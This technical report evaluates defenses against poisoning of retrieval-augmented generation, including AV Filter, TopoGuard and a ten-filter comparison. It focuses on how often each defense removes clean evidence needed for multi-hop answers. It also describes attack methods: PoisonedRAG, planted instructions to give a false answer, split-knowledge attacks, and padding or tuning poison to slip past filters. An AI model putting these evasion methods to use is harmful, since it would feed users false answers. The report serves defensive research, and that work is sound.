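Bridge questions in the standard datasets usually break this assumption because only one passage contains the answer. In the Shirley Temple example, the words "Chief of Protocol" appear only in the passage about her. When the model writes that answer, much of its attention should go to those words, as it would to a false answer in a single poisoned passage. The table uses invented attention shares to show what the filter might do with five clean passages and $\epsilon = 0.4$.

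| Passage | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Film, "Kiss and Tell" | 20% | 40% |
| Sequel, "A Kiss for Corliss" | 12% | 28% |
| Radio series | 10% | 18% |
| Shirley Temple | 48% | removed |
| Village accountant | 10% | 14% |
| Variance | 209.6 | 101 |

The first pass removes the answer passage. Without it, the model can identify the actress but not her post, so attention shifts to the passage about the film, which the second pass removes. The filter then reaches its limit, having removed both supporting passages from a set that contained no poison.

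AV Filter can remove an answer passage because its influence on the answer is too high, while filters that compare passages with the question can remove it because its score is too low. One kind of filter might well remove a passage that the other keeps.

This is an inference, since neither the original paper nor the later test found for this report reports how many supporting passages AV Filter removes on multi-hop questions. Real attention may also be less concentrated than in the example, because the model needs the film's passage to make the connection, and the average over all layers and heads includes many that have little to do with finding the answer.

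An attack can keep the filter from removing the answer passage. If the poisoned passage determines the answer, it draws the most attention, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the filter removes it and stops. If the attack fails and the model answers correctly, Temple's passage could draw the most attention instead, and the filter would remove the true answer and leave the false one in the prompt.

### How often clean sets lose a passage

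Choudhary and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 0.24 on clean sets, where a false positive is a set that loses at least one passage. The table gives the rate for two generators at four thresholds, with every token counted.

| Generator and dataset | $\delta = 40$ | $\delta = 30$ | $\delta = 26.2$ | $\delta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 9% | 11% | 11% | 18% |
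| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 22% | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 27% | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 5% | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 15% | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 24% | 29% | 36% | 45% |

At the threshold in use, the filter removed a passage from between 9% and 36% of clean sets. A looser threshold helps only a little on Natural Questions, where about a quarter of the sets still lost a passage at $\delta = 40$. The answer format also seems to matter. The two versions of RealtimeQA have clean passages of the same average length and probably use the same search results, but the filter removed passages more than twice as often when the questions were not multiple choice.

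The filter removed at most one of ten passages, so an average set-level rate of 24% means that it removed 2.4% of clean passages. About 5% of two-hop chains would lose a supporting passage if the removals were random, and 24% would if every removal hit a supporting passage. The filter picks the passage that gets the most attention, so the true figure is probably well above 5%, if these rates carry over to multi-hop questions.

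A larger $\epsilon$ would not change the set-level rate, because the decision to remove a first passage depends only on the variance, but it could let the filter remove more passages from each flagged set. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the filter could remove up to four passages per flagged set, or almost 10% of all clean passages in total.

In return, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, on average across the same generators and datasets. The signal it relies on, the variance in attention across passages, is weaker than that figure suggests. When Choudhary and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned set for the same question, again using only successful attacks, the poisoned set had the higher variance 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

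### Accuracy on HotpotQA

HotpotQA is the only multi-hop dataset of the four in the paper. The others are Natural Questions and two versions of RealtimeQA. Each test used 100 questions. For HotpotQA, Choudhary and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per question and reported accuracy but no false-positive rate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without an attack and with one poisoned passage, which came either from PoisonedRAG or from an attack that plants an instruction to give the false answer.

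| Generator and setting | No attack | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no filter | 51.0 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B, $\alpha = 5$ | 40.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B, $\alpha = 10$ | 46.0 | 47.8 | 52.6 |
| Mistral-7B, all tokens | 51.0 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2, no filter | 36.0 | 14.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2, $\alpha = 5$ | 27.0 | 27.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2, $\alpha = 10$ | 27.0 | 26.8 | 34.4 |
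| Llama 2, all tokens | 36.0 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o, no filter | 45.6 | 20.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o, $\alpha = 5$ | 45.0 | 37.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o, $\alpha = 10$ | 44.8 | 37.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o, all tokens | 44.2 | 41.2 | 35.6 |

The paper reports that clean accuracy fell by "4–6%" on average, which appears to mean percentage points rather than a relative loss. Averaged over the generators and settings, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on HotpotQA and by 5.8 points on Natural Questions with Wikipedia passages, or 9% and 11% in relative terms. With Google search results, the average losses on the other three datasets were between 3.2 and 4.1 points.

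These averages might be too low. When all tokens are counted, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 have exactly the same clean scores with the filter as without it on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The filter may have removed nothing that mattered, or the table may repeat the unfiltered figures by mistake. With $\alpha = 5$ or 10, the same two generators lost 5 to 11 points on HotpotQA and 10 to 16 on Natural Questions. The published false-positive rates don't cover these settings.

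The attacked columns give indirect evidence that the filter removes useful passages. With $\alpha = 5$ or 10, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 were 7 to 13 points more accurate when the set contained a planted instruction than when it was clean. If the planted passage replaces one of the ten and the filter removes it, nine clean passages remain. A clean set that the filter flags also ends up with nine, but it has lost the passage that drew the most attention. The lower score on clean sets suggests that the model often needed that passage. The gap on Natural Questions was 5 to 9 points, so the problem isn't confined to multi-hop questions. The filter also changes the order of the passages, which could account for some of these differences.

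GPT-4o lost at most 1.4 points on clean HotpotQA sets. The filter used attention scores from Mistral-7B for GPT-4o, so it probably removed much the same passages for both models, and GPT-4o could often answer without them. Many of these questions may not need the retrieved evidence. Choudhary and colleagues also ran RobustRAG's keyword version on the clean HotpotQA sets. It scored 59% with Mistral-7B and 43% with Llama 2, higher than with no defense. Yet they report that the generators always replied "I don't know" when they read these passages one at a time. In that case, RobustRAG discards every passage and gives the model only the question, so those scores would have come from the models' memory. Clean accuracy on these 100 questions therefore doesn't reliably show how much evidence a filter removes.

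The only later test of AV Filter on HotpotQA found for this report is in an attack paper, *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With two PoisonedRAG passages planted among ten, AV Filter lowered the attack success rate from 76.2% to 49.0%. *InceptionRAG* does not report the filter's clean accuracy or how many clean passages it removed.

### Weighing a lost passage against a poisoned one

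Choudhary and colleagues defend their false-positive rate by arguing that losing a few clean passages does less harm than keeping a poisoned one. This argument is reasonable when other passages repeat the lost fact or the generator can supply it without retrieval. It also depends on how common attacks are, because the filter removes clean passages even when no one has attacked the system.

Let $L$ be the accuracy the filter costs on clean questions and $G$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. It raises overall accuracy only if the share of questions under attack exceeds

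$$\frac{L}{L + G}$$

On HotpotQA with $\alpha = 5$ and PoisonedRAG as the attack, this share is 3% for GPT-4o, 25% for Mistral-7B and 42% for Llama 2. An attacker who targets a few questions in a large system would stay far below the figures for Mistral-7B and Llama 2. But the calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad. An operator who considers the attacker's answer much worse than an ordinary mistake could reasonably use the filter even at a lower attack rate.

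AV Filter can also lose more correct answers than it saves when the attack is weak. On Natural Questions with Google results, PoisonedRAG succeeded against an undefended Llama 2 only 5.8% of the time, and the system answered 56.8% of the attacked questions correctly. With AV Filter, accuracy on the same attacked questions fell to between 49.8% and 51.8%, depending on $\alpha$.

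## Flagging sets whose passages are unrelated: TopoGuard

AV Filter looks for one passage that dominates the answer. An attacker can avoid this by spreading a false claim over several passages, none of which states it. *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) calls this a split-knowledge attack and proposes a defense that flags a retrieved set when its passages are only loosely related. This is nearly the opposite of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, which treat similarity as suspicious. But multi-hop questions often need passages on quite different subjects, so TopoGuard could flag a clean set.

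### True passages and a false link

Suppose a user asks which major manufacturer is based in Seattle. One retrieved passage says that Boeing's main facilities are in the city. The attacker plants another saying that Seattle is a hub for international drug trafficking. Dahal and Xiong treat both statements as true, so checking each passage for falsehoods would find nothing. A generator given both might still connect Boeing with drug trafficking.

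To test whether such attacks work, Dahal and Xiong had GPT-4o-mini write 50 questions, each with three legitimate documents and three adversarial ones. Llama-3-8B answered 48 of the 50 correctly from the legitimate documents. When given only the adversarial ones, it gave the false answer to 17 questions (34%) and declined to answer 18 (36%). The adversarial documents left out the correct answer, and the test didn't use a retriever. A real attacker would also have to get these documents retrieved and outweigh any clean passages retrieved with them.

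In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that models join true fragments into false conclusions. They arranged truthful material about six news events into social media posts that hinted at 1,090 rumours. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. But the posts for each rumour all concern the same event, so a filter that looks for unrelated passages would probably miss many of these attacks.

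Pereira et al. (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, describe a related attack that also spreads its false signal over several plausible documents.

### Measuring how easily a set splits

TopoGuard treats the retrieved text as a graph, a set of points joined by links. In the experiments, each point is a sentence. TopoGuard links each sentence to the four whose vectors are most similar to its own. A link's weight is the cosine similarity of the two sentences' vectors, with negative values set to zero.

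If the sentences fall into two unrelated groups, the links between the groups will be weak. Conductance measures this. For any split of the graph into a group $S$ and the rest $\bar{S}$, it compares the weight of the links between the two sides with the weight of all links on the smaller side. Koutis, Miller and Peng (2014), in *A Generalized Cheeger Inequality*, write the conductance of a graph $G$ as

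$$\phi(G) = \min_{S} \frac{\mathrm{cap}(S, \bar{S})}{\min\{\mathrm{vol}(S), \mathrm{vol}(\bar{S})\}}$$

Here $\mathrm{cap}(S, \bar{S})$ is the total weight of the links that cross the split. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(S)$ adds up the link weights of every sentence in $S$, so it counts a link inside $S$ twice. The minimum is taken over all possible splits, and a low value means that the graph almost falls into two pieces.

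Finding the cheapest split takes too long in large graphs, so the basic version of TopoGuard uses the spectral gap instead. Let $W$ be the table of link weights and $D$ a diagonal table with each sentence's total link weight. The normalized Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The spectral gap is the second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, which is 0 if the graph is in separate pieces and rises as the pieces become better connected. Cheeger's inequality ties it to conductance:

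$$\frac{\phi(G)^2}{2} \le \lambda_2 \le 2\phi(G)$$

The attack score is $1 - \min(\lambda_2, 1)$, and TopoGuard flags the set if the score exceeds a threshold.

Three other variants use the same graph. One calculates the conductance of the split given by the second eigenvector, and another, called "modularity", looks for tightly connected communities of sentences. The third, which Dahal and Xiong recommend, is a hybrid that weights the spectral score at 0.4 and a named-entity score at 0.6. The entity score is based on how many of their names the documents share.

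### A graph of six sentences

An invented example uses three sentences from each of the two supporting passages for the Shirley Temple question. Sentences from the same passage have a similarity of 0.6. Sentences from different passages have a similarity of 0.3, except for three pairs at 0.1, and each sentence belongs to exactly one of those pairs. Every sentence links to its four nearest neighbours, so the three weakest pairs get no link.

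Each sentence has links worth $2 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.8$, which gives each passage a volume of 5.4. Six links of 0.3 join the passages, for a total of 1.8. Splitting the graph between the passages is the cheapest cut, so

$$\phi = \frac{1.8}{5.4} \approx 0.33$$

To find the spectral gap, give each sentence about the film the value +1 and each sentence about Temple the value −1. For a film sentence, the weighted sum of its neighbours' values is $2 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. For a Temple sentence it is −0.6. Multiplying by $W$ therefore only rescales the values, which makes them an eigenvector, and

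$$\lambda_2 = 1 - \frac{0.6}{1.8} \approx 0.67$$

Now replace Temple's passage with an unrelated one, so that the six links between the passages weaken to 0.05.

| Second passage | Link weight between passages | Conductance | $\lambda_2$ | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirley Temple | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The unrelated passage raises the score sharply, as intended. But a clean pair with links of 0.05 would also score 0.85, since the calculation uses only similarities. The hybrid can sometimes distinguish the two cases by finding a shared name. Here, the passage about the film names Shirley Temple, as does her own passage, even if the rest of the wording differs.

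Dahal and Xiong also give a theorem under which both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the number of sentences grows, though they describe part of the proof as heuristic. More seriously, the theorem assumes that every attack has a conductance of at most $\delta$ and every clean set has one of at least $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon \ge 2\sqrt{\delta}$. If attacks reached the 0.08 in the example, clean sets would need at least 0.55, but the Shirley Temple pair has only 0.33. The theorem doesn't cover clean questions whose passages are as unrelated as those in an attack.

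### False alarms by distance between the documents

To measure false alarms, Dahal and Xiong ran TopoGuard on clean multi-hop questions, using 2,474 bridge questions from HotpotQA and 1,180 questions from MuSiQue. They split each dataset into quarters by the distance between a question's supporting documents, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the documents' vectors. The table shows the set-level false-positive rate for all questions and for the quarter with the most distant documents.

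| Variant | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, most distant | MuSiQue, all | MuSiQue, most distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral gap | 0.40% | 1.62% | 1.02% | 3.39% |
| Conductance | 0.32% | 1.29% | 1.02% | 3.39% |
| Modularity | 0.81% | 3.23% | 1.36% | 5.42% |
| Hybrid (recommended) | 0.49% | 1.94% | 0.85% | 3.39% |

On both datasets, all of the hybrid's false alarms fell in the most distant quarter. The percentages correspond to only 12 questions from HotpotQA and 10 from MuSiQue, so the exact rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for MuSiQue's most distant quarter is roughly 2% to 6%. The concentration in that quarter is much clearer, because no variant flagged any HotpotQA questions in the three closer quarters.

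Filters that judge the wording don't show this pattern. LlamaGuard-2, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, flagged 2.10% of the closest HotpotQA quarter and 1.29% of the most distant. The extra false alarms on distant documents therefore seem to come from TopoGuard's measure rather than from something else about those questions.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that TopoGuard flags 1% of clean queries. If every false alarm falls in the most distant quarter of queries, the rate there is 4%, and only people who ask questions that connect distant subjects are affected.

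### Clean questions that look like attacks

In an appendix, Dahal and Xiong compare the document distances of clean sets with those of their test attacks.

| Sets | Average document distance |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA, clean | 0.539 |
| HotpotQA, attacks | 0.881 |
| MuSiQue, clean | 0.717 |
| MuSiQue, attacks | 0.917 |
| MuSiQue, clean, most distant quarter | 0.947 |

In the most distant quarter of clean MuSiQue sets, the passages are on average even less alike than those in the attacks on either dataset. Of these clean sets, 76.1% have a greater distance than the median HotpotQA attack. Measuring similarity more precisely can't solve this, because the clean sets have the property that TopoGuard treats as a sign of attack.

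MuSiQue's chains help explain the distances, since a single chain can run from Marie Antoinette to Napoleon's occupation of Vienna. Dahal and Xiong also used two documents per question, although some MuSiQue questions need three or four. If the two documents came from nonadjacent steps, they might not even share a linking entity.

Dahal and Xiong suggest that the question or shared entities could resolve the ambiguity. But their hybrid already includes shared entities, and on MuSiQue it detected slightly fewer attacks than the spectral gap alone (5.6% versus 5.7%). Using the question might help more, since it can show why two distant subjects belong together, but it would be less useful for a bridge question that never names the second subject.

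### Attacks caught and missed

To test detection, Dahal and Xiong replaced one document per question with one that was on topic but semantically disconnected. They chose thresholds that gave 1% false positives on separate development questions. At those thresholds, the hybrid detected 32.6% of the attacks on HotpotQA and 5.6% on MuSiQue. Modularity detected the most, 35.1% and 7.3%, but raised more false alarms on the clean questions.

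The hybrid's AUC looks much better, at 0.952 on HotpotQA and 0.808 on MuSiQue, but AUC also includes performance at thresholds that would flag a large share of clean questions.

We can roughly gauge how informative a flag is by comparing attacks with the clean questions most likely to cause false alarms. On HotpotQA, TopoGuard was about 17 times as likely to flag an attack as a clean question from the most distant quarter, but on MuSiQue it was only 1.6 times as likely.

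The paper emphasizes that the hybrid caught 21 times as many HotpotQA attacks as LlamaGuard-2. That comparison is weak because LlamaGuard looks for unsafe content, and most of the swapped documents probably contained none. A better baseline is a simple average of the similarities between sentences, which caught 20.1% of the HotpotQA attacks. The graph therefore adds something, but much of the signal comes from low similarity between sentences.

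### Ten attacks among 10,000 queries

Real attacks are probably rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. Suppose a system receives 10,000 multi-hop queries, 10 of them under attack. With a false-positive rate of 1%, TopoGuard flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean queries. At its HotpotQA detection rate, it also flags about 3 of the 10 attacks, so only about 3% of its flags are correct. At its MuSiQue detection rate, it catches an average of about 0.6 attacks per 10,000 queries, with the same 100 false alarms.

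The measured false-alarm rates were somewhat lower than the 1% target. At the 0.49% measured on HotpotQA, there would be 49 false alarms for the same 3 detections, so about 6% of the flags would be correct. At the 0.85% measured on MuSiQue, there would be 85 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting computer intrusions. Catching more attacks would not be enough to fix the problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. With one attack per 1,000 interactions, only 8.3% of its interventions are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate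 to 0.1% raises that share to 47.4%.

### Longer sets and other attacks

Each clean set in these tests contained six sentences, three from each of two supporting documents, and none of the distractors a retriever normally returns. A search for the Shirley Temple question can also return passages on the Lord High Treasurer and the village accountant. These have little to do with a 1945 comedy film, so the graph could split into loosely connected groups without any attack. The test attacks replace a document with one that doesn't fit, which has a similar effect to a distractor. TopoGuard may therefore be detecting poor retrieval as much as attacks.

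Retrieving more text can by itself raise the false-positive rate, which rose to between 5.2% and 6.5% when Dahal and Xiong used ten sentences but kept the threshold for six. They recommend choosing a new threshold, which requires only clean queries, whenever the amount of retrieved text changes. That would bring the overall rate back down, but it would not make distant supporting documents easier to tell from attacks.

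The length effect also complicates one robustness result. When an attacker added three random sentences to hide the attack, the hybrid's detection rate rose from 33.0% to 56.8%. The threshold stayed the same, so some of that rise may come from the longer text rather than better recognition of the attack.

An attacker can defeat TopoGuard by planting a document on the same subject as the legitimate ones. When the planted document was one of the 256 most similar to the legitimate one, the hybrid caught only 1.4% of the attacks. TopoGuard also fails against a single PoisonedRAG sentence among five clean ones, with an AUC of 0.455 for the spectral gap and 0.333 for conductance. PoisonedRAG's text resembles the question, so it fits in with the other results. Dahal and Xiong therefore present TopoGuard as an addition to filters that check each passage.

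*GRADA* (2025) reranks retrieved passages using a similar signal to defend against such attacks. It assumes that a poisoned passage resembles the question more than it resembles the legitimate passages, and it lowers the weight of links that could come from copying the question. Like TriShieldRAG's trust score, this could penalize an answer passage that has little in common with the rest of the set.

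### What happens to a flagged set

TopoGuard flags a set but does not identify which passage to remove. If the system discarded every flagged set, a false alarm would cost the question all its evidence, including both supporting passages. Dahal and Xiong consider blocking too aggressive, since a service with a million queries a day would block about 10,000 legitimate ones. They suggest three milder responses, but did not test them:

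- **Warn the generator.** The system keeps the passages and tells the generator to be cautious about claims that combine documents. This preserves the evidence, but every correct multi-hop answer is such a claim, so the generator might hedge or decline to answer.
- **Retrieve again.** The system asks for passages that are more similar to one another. For the Shirley Temple question, this could replace her own passage with another on Corliss Archer and so lose the answer.
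- **Ask a larger checker.** The system sends flagged sets to a language model that judges whether they are attacks. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, Llama-3-8B caught none of the attacks in this role and raised no false alarms. It would have spared the clean questions, but it would also have let every attack through.

A stronger judge might do better, particularly if it also received the question and could check whether the documents form a chain that answers it. The judge would run only on flagged sets, so it would add little computation but could not catch attacks that TopoGuard had missed.

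## Ten filters compared on the same passages

Most of the error rates so far come from separate papers, which used different passages and counted mistakes differently. In their October 2026 preprint, Kumar and Sahaym gave ten filters the same candidate passages and recorded what each one removed. They did not test multi-hop questions on any of their four corpora, so the results show how much clean text these filters delete but not how often they remove a fact that a multi-hop answer needs.

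### Four corpora and ten filters

The corpora contain general knowledge (with questions from Natural Questions), medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each has between 21,000 and 34,000 passages. Kumar and Sahaym took 100 target questions per corpus and used 40 to train their own filter, 20 to set thresholds and 40 for the test. The retriever returned ten candidates per question.

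The main comparison used the PoisonedRAG attack, with five poisoned passages per question. For Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues had written the poisoned passages, and 99% of them reached the candidate sets, leaving about 200 clean passages among the 400 candidates. For the other three corpora, Kumar and Sahaym generated poisoned passages from the attack's template, and they warn that these are probably easier for filters to detect than real attacks.

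Seven of the ten filters are re-implementations of published defenses. The other three are a single learned scorer, built by Kumar and Sahaym themselves, at three thresholds. TrustRAG (first stage only) and RAGDefender look for passages that resemble one another, and a contradiction filter is modelled on ReliabilityRAG. The rest work as follows:

- The perplexity filter removes passages that a small language model, GPT-2, finds unusually hard to predict.
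- RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, proposed, splits each passage in two. It removes the passage if the halves differ too much in perplexity, if either half has a very high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question.
- DRS removes passages whose vectors are displaced in directions along which clean vectors hardly vary.
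- The duplicate filter removes exact and near copies.

For each filter and corpus, the table gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate, both as percentages. The learned scorer uses its standard threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Natural Questions | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100 / 0.5 | 6.2 / 0 | 100 / 0.5 | 55.1 / 0 |
| RAGuard | 19.1 / 6.5 | 0 / 11.5 | 14.6 / 10.4 | 7.8 / 10.8 |
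| DRS | 85.4 / 15.4 | 70.0 / 3.5 | 83.3 / 9.4 | 81.6 / 12.8 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0 / 14.9 | 0 / 1.4 | 0.9 / 66.5 | 0.4 / 14.7 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 33.9 / 2.9 |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8 / 0.5 | 49.6 / 0 | 78.8 / 15.0 | 34.3 / 0 |
| Contradiction filter | 93.5 / 45.8 | 100 / 18.5 | 96.1 / 53.2 | 79.3 / 50.7 |
| Learned scorer | 1.5 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 1.7 | 0.2 / 5.9 |

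The learned scorer has the best results overall, but Kumar and Sahaym don't recommend it as a defense. An attacker who tuned poisoned passages against it got 97.7% of them through. Kumar and Sahaym also built a trivial detector that mostly checks whether a passage contains the question word for word. On Natural Questions, it caught every poisoned passage, because PoisonedRAG copies the question into each one, and it removed only 2.5% of the clean passages. A low miss rate on this test therefore doesn't show that a filter can recognize false content.

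RAGuard relied heavily on the question copied into the poisoned passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the Natural Questions poison, RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Its false-positive rate barely changed, from 6.5% to 6.1%, so a user would still have lost about as much clean evidence.

Most of these results come from re-implementations, which can contain mistakes. An earlier draft of the preprint fitted DRS to 199 clean passages, too few for vectors with 384 dimensions, and the filter then removed 94.5% of the clean medical passages. With the corrected fit, it removed 3.5%. The results for TrustRAG and RAGDefender can be checked against the released programs, whose false-positive rates with ten candidates (12.2% and 5.2%) were reasonably close to the 14.9% and 2.5% here. The other five published filters had no such check.

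### When clean passages outnumber poisoned ones

A filter can remove more clean passages than poisoned ones even if it is much more likely to flag a poisoned passage. Suppose that a retrieved set has $n_c$ clean and $n_p$ poisoned passages, and that the filter has false-positive rate $f$ and miss rate $m$. On average, it removes $f n_c$ clean passages and $(1-m)n_p$ poisoned ones. The first number is larger when

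$$\frac{f}{1-m} > \frac{n_p}{n_c}$$

If a filter flags 15% of clean passages and 95% of poisoned ones, it removes an average of 1.35 clean passages and 0.95 poisoned ones from a set of nine clean passages and one poisoned passage. To remove fewer clean passages than poisoned ones, it would have to flag less than about 10.6% of clean passages.

RAGuard is close to this limit. If its measured rates held for sets with nine clean passages and one poisoned, it would remove the following numbers per question:

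| Corpus | Clean removed | Poisoned removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Medical | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Financial | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Legal | 0.97 | 0.92 |

On three of the four corpora, RAGuard would remove slightly more clean passages than poisoned ones, although it catches at least 85% of the poisoned ones. It evaluates each passage separately, so its removal rates could plausibly carry over to sets with less poison. We can't assume this for TrustRAG or RAGDefender, because both need several similar poisoned passages to detect an attack.

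Without an attack, every passage a filter removes is clean. The filter with the 15% rate would remove, on average, 1.5 passages from each set of ten. If one question in 100 were under attack, it would remove about 150 clean passages and 0.95 poisoned ones per 100 questions, or roughly 158 clean passages for each poisoned one. TopoGuard had the same problem when attacks were rare, but its false alarms flagged whole sets rather than single passages.

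Many of the removed passages are distractors, so this imbalance doesn't by itself make a filter harmful. But a filter that removes an average of 1.5 passages per set has many chances to remove one of the two that a two-hop question needs.

### When the filter prefers clean passages

It is worse for a filter to remove clean passages at a higher rate than poisoned ones ($f > 1 - m$), as the contradiction filter did on all four corpora. On Natural Questions, it removed 45.8% of the clean passages (roughly 93) and 6.5% of the poisoned ones (roughly 13).

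A filter like this increases the poisoned share of the retrieved set. If the set had five clean and five poisoned passages, these rates would leave an average of 2.7 clean and 4.7 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share would rise from 50% to 63%. Deleting passages at random would leave that share unchanged on average.

ReliabilityRAG's failure was partly predictable. The filter keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another, and the five poisoned passages all support the same false answer. Its main guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the relevant passages are poisoned, but here about half of the candidates were.

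The filter also seems to omit ReliabilityRAG's first step, in which the generator answers the question from each passage separately so that the entailment model can compare short answers. Kumar and Sahaym describe their version only as an entailment model that finds contradictions, with the same 0.5 threshold and the same search for the largest consistent set. Their list of every use of a language model in the evaluation doesn't include writing an answer from each passage. They also excluded RobustRAG from the comparison because it has to run a generator on every passage.

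Their version therefore probably compares whole passages. Two clean passages can differ on many details irrelevant to the question, and an entailment model might treat some of these differences as contradictions. Comparing short answers would avoid many of these mistakes, but it creates a separate problem because linked facts lead to different answers. The 45.8% is thus evidence against comparing whole passages when half of them are poisoned, but it is not ReliabilityRAG's false-positive rate.

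Perplexity filters can also remove a larger share of clean passages than of poisoned ones. Cheng and colleagues tested one against PoisonedRAG, and it removed 69.7% of the clean passages and 59.3% of the poisoned ones on Natural Questions, and 70.4% of the clean and 41.3% of the poisoned on HotpotQA. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the retriever and don't explain how they set the filter's threshold. Kumar and Sahaym used a much stricter standard for flagging a passage, so their perplexity filter removed almost no passages, clean or poisoned, on Natural Questions.

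### The same cutoffs on different documents

TrustRAG's fixed cutoffs produced a false-positive rate of 1.4% on medical abstracts and 66.5% on financial reports. If errors were independent, both passages in a two-hop chain would survive filtering 97% of the time on the medical abstracts and 11% of the time on the financial reports. The average rate over all four corpora, 24.4%, would be a poor estimate for any one of them.

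Kumar and Sahaym don't explain this difference, but the passages on financial reports probably resemble one another much more than those in the other corpora. Companies describe revenue, tax and pensions in similar terms every year, often in tables with the same layout, so a filter that searches for near-copies would remove passages from ordinary reports. The duplicate filter removed 15.0% of the clean financial passages but at most 0.5% of those in the other corpora, which supports this explanation.

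This could matter a lot for multi-hop questions about a company's own documents. Comparing revenue across two years may require two reports that are nearly identical except for the year and the figures. TrustRAG could remove both as near-duplicates, even though each contains a figure needed for the comparison.

Setting a filter's threshold from clean data helps only if those data resemble the passages being filtered. DRS and the perplexity filter both had a target false-positive rate of 1%, but averaged over the four corpora, DRS removed 10.3% of clean passages and the perplexity filter removed 0.3%. RAGuard removed 9.8%, close to its target of 10%. The perplexity and RAGuard thresholds were set using at most 200 clean passages per corpus, so a few unusual passages could change them considerably.

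### Poison padded to normal length

An attacker can also change how many clean passages a filter removes. The generated medical poison passages were about 42 words long, much shorter than the clean abstracts. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length, first with sentences from clean passages and then with the words of those sentences in random order. Random order keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the meaning, which helps separate the effect of length from that of content. The table again gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate, in percent.

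| Filter | Original poison | Padded with clean sentences | Padded with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0 / 1.4 | 78.1 / 1.7 | 82.7 / 1.3 |
| RAGDefender | 0 / 5.5 | 40.5 / 59.9 | 15.1 / 36.4 |
| RAGuard | 0 / 11.5 | 51.9 / 10.3 | 0 / 11.0 |
| Perplexity | 6.2 / 0 | 36.1 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Learned scorer | 0 / 0 | 98.5 / 0 | 98.6 / 0 |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender both look for similar passages, but they failed in opposite ways. Different padding probably made the poisoned passages less alike, so most fell below TrustRAG's fixed cutoffs and stayed in. TrustRAG's false-positive rate hardly changed.

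RAGDefender has no such cutoff and always removes as many passages as it estimates to be poisoned. Once padding had made clean and poisoned passages harder to tell apart, the filter removed 59.9% of the clean ones and 59.5% of the poisoned ones, which is no better than choosing at random. On the legal corpus, padding with clean sentences raised its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 30.6%.

A filter's false-positive rate under one attack may not hold under another, even with the same questions and corpus. In a separate test on Natural Questions, Kumar and Sahaym tuned poisoned passages against their learned scorer, then tested the other filters on the same passages. TrustRAG's false-positive rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7% and RAGDefender's from 4.0% to 23.9%, though the starting rates differ from those in the main comparison. An attacker who only wants the system to fail might succeed just by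 making a filter delete the correct evidence.

The content of the padding mattered more than its length for RAGuard and the perplexity filter. Adding clean sentences lowered a passage's average perplexity and helped it pass, while adding shuffled words raised its perplexity and made it easy to detect.

### How a good AUC can hide a bad threshold

AUC depends only on how a score ranks passages. Suppose every clean passage scores 0.01 and every poisoned one scores 0.90. The AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups. If a change in the attack lowers all the poisoned scores to 0.40, the AUC is still 1, but the filter misses every poisoned passage. If a new corpus raises the clean scores to 0.60 instead, the AUC stays at 1, but the filter removes every clean passage.

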